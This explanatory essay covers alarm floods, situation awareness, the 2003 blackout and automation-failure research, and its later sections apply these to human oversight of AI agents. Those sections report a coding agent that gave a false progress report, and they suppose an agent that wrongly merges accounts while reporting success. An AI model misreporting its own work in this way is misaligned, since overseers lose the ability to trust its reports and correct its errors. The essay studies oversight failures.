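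Other industries had faster floods. Jenkinson told the 1997 conference that nuclear plants typically aimed for a peak of six alarms a minute but got 600. Another speaker described a blast furnace that had produced up to 500 a minute. At either rate, an operator receives more alarms in two seconds than the guidance allows in ten minutes. An empty alarm list can also be dangerous. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, a software failure left grid operators without alarms they relied on.

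### Reducing the number of alarms

Plants deal with floods mainly through alarm rationalisation, in which a team of operators and engineers decides which alarms should exist and records why. For each alarm, the team asks what the operator should do, how long that takes, and what will happen if nobody responds. HSE advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. If an alarm requires no action, the team can remove it or turn it into a status message.

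A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that plants with reasonable alarm figures start with the "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat frequently and unnecessarily. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with about 11,000 alarms, 70 produced half of the alerts in March 1997, according to Campbell Brown's notes. A team can also test proposed changes by applying them to last month's alarm log and counting the alerts that would have remained.

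Grouping combines several alarms with the same cause into one. Sizewell B has four duplicate sets of reactor protection equipment, and treating them together would have cut their alarms from 696 to 233. Other rules depend on the state of the plant. A low-pressure alarm that matters in normal running may mean nothing during start-up, so the software can hide it then. The software can also show that a pump has tripped and hide the low-flow alarm that follows.

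Re-ranking corrects alarm systems that give too many alarms high priority. Foord describes a Mediterranean gas platform where 3,000 of the 6,000 alarms had top priority, so the operators could not tell which to answer first. A North Sea oil platform had 189 emergency alarms for two operators, compared with a benchmark of about 20 per operator. Nuclear submarines have only about 30 "alarms", for conditions that could kill someone or sink the vessel, and everything else is a "warning".

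Experienced operators can disagree widely about which alarms are useful. Atkinson had them work through simulated disturbances and rate each alarm on a five-point scale, from one that required action to one that was a nuisance. Thirteen operators rated the same 28 alarms in one exercise, and six rated the same 23 in another. Agreement was 0.18 in the first exercise and 0.20 in the second, on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even tentative conclusions usually require 0.67. All 13 operators said that one of the 28 alarms required action, but another received every rating from "action" to "little use". If a review asks only one or two operators which alarms to remove, operators on the next shift may give different answers.

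Rationalisation can reduce the number of alarms. Sizewell B grouped alarms, demoted some automatically and had a way to set repeating ones aside. It averaged 730 alerts a day, about one every two minutes, where it would otherwise have had about 6,500. Most of the rest still reached the control room as lower-ranked information messages. At BP's Grangemouth refinery, software that changed the alarm settings to suit the state of the plant removed 18% of the alarms during one shutdown and 23.5% during another. ProSys, which makes the software, reported a much bigger drop on a fired heater, from 176 alarms to 14 in a 45-minute period during a shutdown.

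Removing most of the alarms from a large flood can still leave a flood. Limiting each Milford Haven operator to ten alarms in ten minutes would have meant removing 92% of the alarms. The reduction at the fired heater was that large, but the reductions at Grangemouth were far smaller. If a nuclear plant removes three-quarters of a flood of 600 alarms a minute, 150 a minute remain.

### Whether fewer alarms help diagnosis

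Alarm counts are easy to collect, and most standards rely on them. According to *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, only a small fraction of standards and guidelines consider what operators do in response. A plant can therefore meet its targets without anyone checking whether its operators find faults sooner. Bransby and Jenkinson, quoted by Atkinson, wrote that an alarm system exists "to make things happen inside the operator's head".

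The most careful test is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000). Six crews of two professional operators each completed 16 trials in a full simulator at Halden in Norway, using eight alarm designs in an easier and a harder scenario. In some designs, software removed nuisance alarms, which cut the number of alarms by about half. In others, it also removed redundant alarms, for a combined reduction of about three-quarters.

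The operators preferred the largest reduction, which they said made important alarms easier to identify and understand. They did not name any important information that the software had removed. But the reduction had little effect on how well they controlled the plant, how much they knew about its state, or their workload. Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively under every design. The researchers concluded that all the designs were good, that the control room offered plenty of other information, and that operators changed where they looked to suit the design.

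They considered and rejected the possibility that flaws in the experiment had hidden a larger effect. Still, crews that succeed every time have little room to improve, and with six crews a modest benefit would be easy to miss. The experiment shows that good operators in a well-equipped control room can cope with many unnecessary alarms, but not how they would have managed at Milford Haven, with hardly any useful alarm priorities and no overview of the process.

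Earlier experiments reviewed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report gave mixed results. In a 1985 experiment, seven crews worked through 12 scenarios, and removing about half the alarms did not improve their diagnosis. They detected 81% of events that occurred early in a scenario but only 51% of those that occurred late, and filtering did not help with this either. The comparison is hard to interpret because one of the filtered versions also had a new graphic display. In a 1982 test, diagnosis was more accurate with fewer alarms, but only for some disturbances, and the participants were inexperienced students looking at static screens.

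The benefits are clearer for noticing a second problem. In the late 1980s, Fujita tested a Mitsubishi alarm system by having nine crews of three operators deal with simulated malfunctions. The system used colour to separate alarms that needed action from the rest, and its rules reduced the number with high priority. Crews were no quicker to identify the first fault, but in three of four scenarios they found a second one sooner. Fujita concluded that the system made them less fixated on the first event. In a 1992 test with 15 licensed operators, hiding the alarms that normally accompany a shutdown halved the number of unusual alarms that operators missed, compared with a conventional panel.

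The unseen flare-drum alarm at Milford Haven and the surge-tank alarm in Reg's story are failures of this kind. Each warned of a developing danger that needed action, but came while the operators were busy with something else. If the finding from these experiments holds for real plants, the operators would have been more likely to notice these warnings if there had been fewer alarms. Fewer alarms would have been less help in working out why the debutaniser was filling, because no alarm indicated that valve B was shut.

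Removing consequences from the list may make the cause harder to find, because their pattern and timing are evidence to someone who knows the plant. For this reason, one operator in the 1992 test objected to hiding the usual shutdown alarms, and many of the Halden operators said the order of alarms helped them work out what had started an event. Stanton and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators took more actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control when an advanced system removed 80% of the alarms. The researchers who ran it suggested that the extra actions and time reflected more effective diagnosis, but they did not show this.

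Stanton and colleagues took their experiment as further evidence against blocking alarms, because the share of targets among the messages had no effect on how well the volunteers detected them. But that share was only 2%, 6% or 10%, so at least 90% of the messages in every list were irrelevant. The experiment also had only five volunteers for each combination of share and speed, so it could have missed a real difference. Instead of blocking alarms, Stanton and colleagues recommended defining and presenting them better, which is much of what a rationalisation team does.

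A rule for hiding alarms is also reliable only for faults its designers foresaw. If the software hides every low-flow alarm after a pump trips, it will also hide one caused by a valve that stuck shut at the same time. As a compromise, the Halden operators wanted hidden alarms to stay available on a separate screen. This keeps the evidence, but an operator who suspects nothing has little reason to open that screen.

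Sometimes the better change is to add an alarm. Software can raise one when an expected event does not happen, for example when a control rod does not insert fully after a reactor shutdown. The nuclear crews who noticed that humidity was rising too little did this kind of check in their heads. At Milford Haven, an alarm on the debutaniser's mass balance could have directed the operators to the blocked outlet hours before the flare drum filled, provided it was not just another of nearly 1,800 high-priority alarms.

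## Situation awareness and how operators lose it

An alarm reports a single event or out-of-range reading. Operators still have to combine it with everything else they know to work out what the system is doing. The American engineer Mica Endsley calls the result situation awareness and divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. According to *State-of-Science*, a review of the research, hardly anyone used the term before Endsley and others began writing about it in the late 1980s.

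*The Use of Eye Tracking as a Measure of Situation Awareness* (Gooris, Peres and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the three levels with a power grid diagram in which each transmission line has a small pie chart. At the perception level, the operator notices the size and colour of one chart and the percentage printed in it. At the comprehension level, she concludes from these that the line is carrying more power than its limit. At the projection level, she foresees that the line may disconnect unless power stations at the receiving end produce more or those at the sending end produce less.

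Grid operators have contingency analysis software to help with projection. It takes the present state of the grid and calculates what would happen if any one line or generator failed. A grid is supposed to survive any single loss of this kind, so when the calculation shows an overload, the operators have to act before anything has gone wrong.

### Freezing the simulation

Researchers usually measure awareness with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. They stop a simulation at a random moment, blank the screens and question the operator. They might ask a grid operator which lines are near their limits, whether the area has enough generation to meet demand, and which line would overload first if a certain power station failed. They then compare the answers with what the simulator recorded. The operator can't prepare because she doesn't know when the simulation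 will stop.

The method interrupts the work it measures, and no one can use it on a real grid. It also tests memory, so an operator who has forgotten a reading but could find it in two seconds scores no better than one who does not know where to look.

Gooris and colleagues tried tracking eye movements instead, in a pilot study with three people who knew the simulator well. A simulated tornado disconnected three lines, and the participants had to keep the rest of the grid running. When they opened a generator's control box, they looked at the area for setting its output about 38 times, for nearly 17 seconds in all, but at the limits on that output only about 12 times, for under four seconds. They often requested more power from a generator than it could produce, and so got no extra power. Eye tracking doesn't interrupt the exercise, but it records only where people look, so it can show at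 best what they perceived, not whether they understood what it implied.

A more basic objection is that the concept is circular. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that researchers could blame an operator's wrong response on lost situation awareness when the wrong response was their only evidence of the loss. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, has argued that "loss of situation awareness" often only describes the difference between what people knew at the time and what investigators know afterwards.

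SAGAT largely resolves Flach's objection in the laboratory. It scores operators on their answers rather than on how well they run the system, so experimenters can check whether the score matches performance. Accident investigators have no such score, because nobody paused the system to question the operators. Panteli and Kirschen, in *Situation awareness in power systems*, note that inadequate awareness has been named as a factor in several large grid disturbances. In an accident report, that phrase describes what happened, and an explanation has to identify what people did not know and why.

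### The operator's running picture

Bainbridge described much the same thing as situation awareness before that term became common. She called it working storage, and distinguished it from the short-term memory people use for a telephone number. It consists of predictions and decisions about the process, not raw readings. A grid operator who has been at work all morning may not remember the exact flow on a line, but she may well remember that the southern lines can't take much more, that losing the nuclear plant would overload them, and that she has therefore asked another plant to raise its output.

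Manual operators came in early because it takes a few minutes to read the instruments but longer to work out what the readings imply for the next few hours. Someone who has spent the shift watching automatic controls may have seen the same readings as a manual operator, but has had few decisions to make and so has drawn fewer conclusions from them.

How much the operator's picture of the system matters depends on how fast the system can fail. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge thought even an up-to-date picture would be useless and the response must be automatic. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. The picture is most valuable between these extremes, when there is time to act but little time to investigate. Bainbridge suggested that operators could sometimes gain time in these cases with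 emergency responses they had practised until they could carry them out without thinking.

### Out of the loop

People who have been watching automation often take over more slowly, or less well, than people who have been controlling the system. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, connect it with lapses of vigilance, too much trust in the computer, loss of awareness and faded manual skills. They include people whose job is to watch a computer's actions and accept or reject them, as users do when an AI agent asks for permission.

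A NASA lecture distinguishes failing to notice that something is wrong from failing to understand what is wrong. In its example of the first, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 did not monitor engine thrust while one engine was losing power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, masking the problem much as the controller in the earlier example masked the tank's leak. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

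Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether people also lose understanding. Their participants solved car-navigation problems with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, at one of five levels of control. Some participants decided everything themselves, some chose after seeing the system's recommendation, some had to approve the system's choice before it took effect, and some could only veto it. At the fifth level, the system decided and acted alone. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

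After the failure, participants who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually throughout. They also had lower situation awareness. They could report the facts in front of them about as well as the manual group, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the task. The loss of situation awareness was smaller at levels of automation that left participants some control.

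Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving an answer, because perception should have suffered too if boredom or blind trust had made people stop looking. This fits Bainbridge's account, in which people build their picture of the situation by making decisions. The experiment provides less evidence about diagnosis, since the participants had to choose a route, not find out why the expert system had failed. But people lost situation awareness even in this task, which is unlike stabilising a chemical reactor, so the loss does not depend entirely on a fast-moving physical process.

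A later experiment by Kaber and Endsley complicated the result. They had 30 university students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. They tested ten levels of automation, which differed in whether the student, the computer or both monitored the screen, worked out options, chose one and carried it out. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer handed full control back to the student three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the experimenters froze the task three times to ask SAGAT questions.

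*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that students recovered worse from a failure when a computer had been carrying out the actions for them. But their awareness was higher when the computer had been selecting the options. They may have had more attention for the screen when they didn't have to choose. Giving a decision to a computer therefore does not always reduce awareness, and recovery depends on more than awareness. The awareness questions and the failures came in separate trials, so it is hard to tell whether students who knew more at a given moment would have recovered faster.

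### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that the control room of FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, received its last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm software had stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. Operators stopped receiving alarms, and the system had no alarm to signal that the software had failed.

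The main computer running the alarm software failed at 14:41. A backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main computer at 15:08. They saw that every expected process was running and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff had not asked the operators whether alarms were arriving, and the investigators found no sign that they had told the control room about the fault.

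Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing the high-voltage lines that brought power to Cleveland. Lines sag as they heat up, and the company had let trees grow too tall beneath them. At 15:05 a line carrying only 44% of its rated load touched a tree and shut off, and its power moved to the remaining lines. A second line hit a tree at 15:32, and a third shut off for good at 15:41.

There had already been a warning on the third line, which switched off and back on at 14:27. Five minutes later American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility that owned the other end, phoned to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had not noticed the event, and they discussed the call at 14:51 but did not pursue it. AEP phoned again at 15:19, after confirming the event at its substation. A FirstEnergy operator replied that without any alarms he saw no problem. FirstEnergy's mistake made AEP's staff doubt their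 own correct information, and a minute later they decided to treat the recordings from their equipment as a "fluke".

From about 15:35, power stations were calling too. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported a voltage spike and said his meter was still bouncing around. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect trouble, but one of them thought it must be "somebody else's problem". At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator told the IT staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating. Around 15:45, the shift supervisor warned his manager that they seemed to be losing the system.

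Even then, the control room operators did not understand the state of the grid. A tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line hit a tree but named the wrong line, and the operator's screen showed that line still carrying power. At 15:56, PJM, which coordinated the grid to the east, phoned to say that another major line, Sammis-Star, was overloaded. FirstEnergy could not confirm this and concluded that AEP must have lost something.

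Sammis-Star disconnected at 16:05:57, and within minutes the failures spread across the north-eastern United States and into Ontario. The outage affected 61,800 megawatts of demand and an estimated 50 million people in eight states and the province. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the outage by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.5% of what was eventually lost, before Sammis-Star failed.

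At Milford Haven, an alarm every two or three seconds made it obvious that the plant was in trouble, but not why. In Ohio, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Most of FirstEnergy's monitoring system was still collecting accurate measurements and sending them to its neighbours. The operators could have found the lines that were out of service by checking their screens one at a time, but they had no reason to look. De Keyser and Woods called this fixation "everything is OK".

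The operators' assumption was understandable. Silence from an alarm system is good evidence that nothing serious has happened, but only while somebody knows the system works. Kaber and Endsley describe a similar accident in Detroit in 1987, when a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off without setting the wing flaps. The warning system they relied on to alert them had failed, and all but one of the people on board died.

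Other checks had failed in Ohio too. The Midwest grid coordinator, MISO, had software that should have warned of the danger. An analyst switched off its automatic five-minute runs to fix an error, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. Further trouble kept the software from fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before Sammis-Star failed. FirstEnergy had its own contingency analysis, but nobody appears to have consulted it that afternoon. After the first line was lost, it could have shown that losing the second would push another line beyond its emergency limit.

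The clues were also spread among several operators, who took different calls and kept separate handwritten logs. The one responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the others. The Task Force thought the failure to share information was the main reason they were slow to put the clues together. A test of any one operator's awareness would not have shown that the operators, as a group, had enough information to see that something was badly wrong.

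The Task Force gave "inadequate situational awareness" as one of the main causes of the blackout. It used the phrase for the stalled alarms, the IT staff's silence and the missing contingency analysis, among other things. Flach and Dekker's complaint applies here, because these are different faults with different remedies. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, also refused in its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, and instead blamed the decisions and omissions of people and organisations.

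The blackout is weaker evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem than it might seem. At 13:22, less than an hour before the alarms failed, FirstEnergy's voltage operator was phoning power stations for help because voltages were "sagging all over the system". He was not passively watching a machine. His colleagues' understanding of the system went out of date because new information stopped reaching them or they dismissed it. In the navigation experiment, people had all the information but did not work out what it meant. Better alarms would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

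### Joining a long agent run

An engineer called to an agent that has been running for hours starts without knowing what it has been doing. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer must keep track of the agent's goals, its present state, its past actions, and its plan for the remaining steps. The engineer has to reconstruct all of this and also find out what the agent has done outside its own workspace, such as sending emails or altering records.

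*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) gives an example from a recorded session in which a coding agent was working on Azure SDK for Java, a software library. The agent tried to open a script at the wrong location and failed, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that the code lacked a step for setting up authenticated access to npm, a service that supplies software packages, even though it had already opened the file containing that step.

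An overseer can perceive both errors just by reading the relevant lines of the trace. The failed attempt to open the script is easy to understand because it produced an error. The false report looks like any other progress report, and she can recognise it only by comparing it with the file. She then has to foresee what the agent would do if she let it continue. It might, for instance, add a second setup step and break a working installation. The paper uses the session to ask whether a person should take over, check later claims more carefully, or let the agent carry on. The answer depends on that projection, which a list of past errors doesn't supply.

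Overseers can save time by reading an agent's summary of its own work, but the summary can mislead them as FirstEnergy's screens misled its operators. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. FirstEnergy's IT staff similarly assumed that their system was working because every process was running. Overseers could make the same mistake when a run finishes without an error message.

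Unlike a grid operator, the overseer of an agent can usually pause the run while she reads the trace. When control-room operators lack situation awareness, much of the harm comes from having to act before they have time to develop it, so that part of the finding applies poorly to overseeing agents.

The 7,230-word log from the question about presidents' birthplaces still takes half an hour to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. That is as long as the most careful manual operators allowed themselves before taking over a whole plant. For a run of several hours, an overseer has to read selectively, and to do that well she needs some idea of what she is looking for.

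The loss of comprehension that Endsley and Kiris found is more likely to carry over to AI pipelines, because it came from leaving the decisions to a machine. A user who has approved an agent's steps all afternoon may remember most of them and still not know why the agent chose one design over another. She can pause to work that out, but she will have to do much of the thinking she skipped. No one has yet shown how long this takes compared with how long she would have needed to do the work herself, and the difference could be small if the trace is well organised.

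Pausing an agent also helps less when other things keep changing. Coworkers may edit the same files while the agent is stopped, so that its plan no longer fits those files. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the details an overseer needs are spread across components that can change or disappear. An agent that manages live servers is even more like the grid. If it is stopped halfway through a change, customers keep using the partly changed servers, and the engineer who takes over has to work out the servers' state while it keeps changing.

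## Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

If supervising a machine leaves people less able to cope when it fails, the effect should grow as the machine takes over more of the work. Experimenters test this by giving people different amounts of automation and then letting something fail. Most participants have been students, who on average recovered worse after more extensive automation. Licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator did not, but researchers still disagree about whether that experiment was a fair test.

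### Stages and levels

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens introduced the usual way to compare amounts of automation in 2000. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might alert a nurse to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and give the drug through an infusion pump. The hospital can automate only some of these stages, so a doctor may still choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis.

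The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. When choosing an action, for example, a program at a low level of automation offers the person several options. At a higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides without human input.

Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it works at a higher level, covers a later stage, or covers more stages. These criteria rank systems without measuring how far apart they are, and some pairs can't be ranked. Suppose one AI agent does all the analysis of a company's accounts but leaves every correction to the accountant, while another leaves most of the analysis to her but suggests a few corrections. The first works at a higher level in analysis, but the second covers a later stage, so neither clearly has the higher degree of automation.

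### The lumberjack effect

A higher degree of automation is expected to improve results while the automation works and worsen them when it fails. Wickens named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested it in a meta-analysis, combining the results of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation.

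The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the time taken to identify a fault, the accuracy of a decision, or how closely someone kept a reading to its target. Few reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and then by how well people did. They recorded a tie wherever a difference in performance was not statistically significant.

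Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one had the better result, minus the number in which it had the worse result, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Ties need a small correction. If an experiment compared three degrees of automation and the highest had a better result than the other two, which tied, the corrected tau is .816.

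Averaged across the experiments, the results were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 |
| Performance after returning to manual work | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −.242 |

These averages fit the lumberjack effect, but they measure the consistency of the pattern rather than its size. In an experiment with only two conditions, any significant difference gives a tau of 1 or −1, whether it is a second or a minute.

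The evidence for the benefit is also much stronger than the evidence for the harm to manual performance and situation awareness. Both harmful effects just passed the usual 5% threshold in one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Using one-sided tests is defensible because the researchers had made a prediction. With two-sided tests, the probability of getting such results by chance would have been about 6% for manual performance and 10% for situation awareness, so neither would have passed.

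Results differed between experiments. In five of the nine that measured a return to manual work, people did worse after more automation. Awareness fell in five experiments, including the navigation study by Endsley and Kiris, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Some of the awareness scores were indirect, because the meta-analysis could count following wrong advice, or missing something the automation had missed, as lost awareness. Flach's warning about circular reasoning applies to those scores.

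### The boundary between analysing and choosing

The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a return to manual work.

Onnasch and her colleagues explained this by the generation effect, the finding that people better remember what they produce themselves. Someone who chooses each action has to keep working out what state the system is in, and Bainbridge thought operators maintained their picture of a process in the same way. Onnasch's team therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever difficulty taking over from the automation would be a serious problem. They did not think this would remove the risk, and they doubted the popular advice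 to automate to a medium degree, because each increase in automation seemed to have some drawback.

The figure of −.90 deserves less confidence than its size suggests. The individual results imply that only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both. The boundary makes psychological sense, but other laboratories still need to confirm it as a finding about failures.

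This finding also needs to be confirmed in studies of professionals. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. The pattern was not noticeably different with experts, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. The data came from a 2002 experiment at Halden, where the alarm-reduction study also took place. Eight crews used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through a procedure and can carry out some of it for them. Each crew worked through four scenarios, one by hand and three with increasing degrees of automation.

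A scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system. For about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, which control the larger relief valves, and checked that every relief valve had shut. As at Three Mile Island, one relief valve stayed open, and the right response was to close a block valve. The experimenters then introduced a disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, that activated the relief system. Later the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused trouble again.

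The degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly or how well the crews dealt with these events, or on their workload. Measured awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The task was hard enough that a large difference would have shown, because some crews thought of the block valve early, others late, and some never solved the scenario.

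Other research from the same programme supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes an earlier experiment in a French simulator, where automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how participants handled failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers, who worked alone and were free to ignore the procedure system. In 2009, Halden researchers let automation take a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, then searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, but when they examined these more closely, they did not find the expected loss of performance.

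A study from 1998 raised a more awkward problem, which is that the degree of automation is hard to measure. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They tried counting the devices, adding up how long they were active, and subtracting manual work. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any classification. If experts cannot agree on a measure for a plant where every controller is documented, ranking two agentic pipelines by degree of automation will be at least as difficult.

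Jamieson and Skraaning argued in 2018 that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory results cannot predict what happens in a real control room. That claim goes further than their evidence, because a null result in one simulator may mean either that the effect is absent there or that training and teamwork make up for it. Balfe et al. studied another complex control task in *Impact of Automation* and found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. These results show that automation can help during a disturbance, provided it keeps working.

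### Did the automation fail?

That proviso was the main point of a reply to the Halden study, published in the same issue of *Human Factors*. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that a valve had failed in the Halden experiment, but the procedure system had not. A proper test would have made the procedure system break down, recommend a wrong step, or leave out a critical fact about the relief valves. A more capable system that still works might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

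The procedure system had in fact stopped because the relief valves were not in the state that the next step required. Endsley agreed with most of the criticisms of the experiment but rejected this one, because automation often fails in this way. Even so, stopping is a mild kind of failure, since it misleads no one and the crew can see that the system needs attention.

The experiment's measure of awareness was weaker. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator may know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. SAGAT tests the second kind of knowledge by freezing the simulation and questioning the operator. The Halden researchers wanted to avoid interrupting the crews, and they pointed out that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself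 included very indirect measures. Both points are fair, but ratings of importance still don't test what operators knew at the time. The reported rise in awareness is therefore poor evidence against the lumberjack effect, though the finding about performance doesn't depend on these ratings.

Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series, which gave the analysis an estimated 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no significant effect on response time or performance. The analysis probably would have detected a large effect, but it could have missed a smaller one.

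Another objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance. Without that measurement, it could not show whether the automation had benefits to weigh against any drawbacks. This matters for judging the overall trade-off, but less for judging whether crews handled failures worse.

The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the system as automation increased, and both trends were statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the disputed question directly. The experimenters suspected that the crews were reacting to an unfamiliar system, or simply disliked it. But the crews may really have been less involved and made up for it with extra effort, in which case a busier night or a smaller crew might have produced worse results.

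Wickens and colleagues ended by calling the question open. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion and continued to warn designers that evidence from complex work is lacking. The two sides are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, because both accept that there are few good experiments with professionals.

### The exchange of 2024

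By then the argument had turned to definitions. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about it. The narrow definition covers only breakdowns of the automation itself, while the broad one covers almost any unexpected behaviour, including cases where the automation did what its designers intended and the operator misunderstood it. Their article appeared with 15 commentaries.

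One proposed classification separates breakdowns inside the automation, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic failures, in which the automation may work as designed but respond to bad information or to conditions it was not built for. One example of a systemic failure is the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines aircraft near Amsterdam. A faulty altimeter gave the automatic throttle a reading close to ground level, and the throttle cut the engines to idle as it would for a landing. A third category covers designs that mislead people, for instance by hiding which mode the automation is in.

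In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke welcomed the idea of systemic failures and wanted to extend the analysis to the whole system of people and machines. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed a different classification but agreed that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them. If it stops helping or behaves wrongly, operators consider it to have failed, whichever component is to blame. That is true for someone keeping an aircraft flying, but the component matters more to someone diagnosing the failure, because repairing the throttle software does not repair the altimeter.

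Very few studies have tested how people cope with systemic failures. In another of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed research on automated road vehicles and found only two studies that had included a systemic failure. Many of the studies they reviewed had tested drivers on similar takeovers, in which the automation hands back control.

Endsley also argued that because a relief valve stuck open in every scenario of the Halden experiment, the crews would have been expecting it after the first. The experimenters replied that crews still differed widely in whether and when they found the solution. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but not that the failure still surprised the crews. People generally detect a first failure less well than later ones.

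She also cited a collection of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which she attributed to pilots being out of the loop or having poor situation awareness. These cases show that the problem affects experienced professionals, but not that more automation makes it more likely, because nobody counted the flights on which similar automation failed and the pilots coped. Endsley reads the lumberjack effect as a matter of probability, which is more plausible than a rule that must hold in every control room. Her reading is also harder to refute, because a single null result is only weak evidence against it.

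### Agents that err and agents that meet a fault

The distinction that divided these researchers is useful for thinking about AI agents. Suppose an agent cleaning a company's customer records decides that two people with the same name are one person and merges their accounts. The fault is the agent's own decision. To correct it, the overseer has to take over decisions she has not been making, which is the situation the lumberjack effect describes.

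The overseer also has to discover the mistake. In the experiments on returning to manual work, the automation broke down completely, so nobody could overlook the failure. But an agent that has merged the wrong accounts may report only that it has finished. *Looks Fine to Me* documents what can happen as a result.

In a 2026 study, 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on the others.

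Suppose a server's disk fills up, and an agent whose job is to keep the service running moves old files elsewhere and restarts the database. The fault is outside the agent. If the agent works properly and reports what it did, the engineer is in much the same position as the Halden crews, and more automation need not leave her worse off. If the agent can't restart the database and stops, she has to take over, but at least she knows where it got stuck.

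A case like the Amsterdam crash combines the two. A monitoring tool might wrongly report that a disk is full, leading the agent to delete files to make room. Every step in the trace makes sense given that report, so an engineer who checks only the agent's reasoning will find nothing wrong. She also has to check the report itself. The student experiments and the Halden study provide little evidence of how well she would do this.

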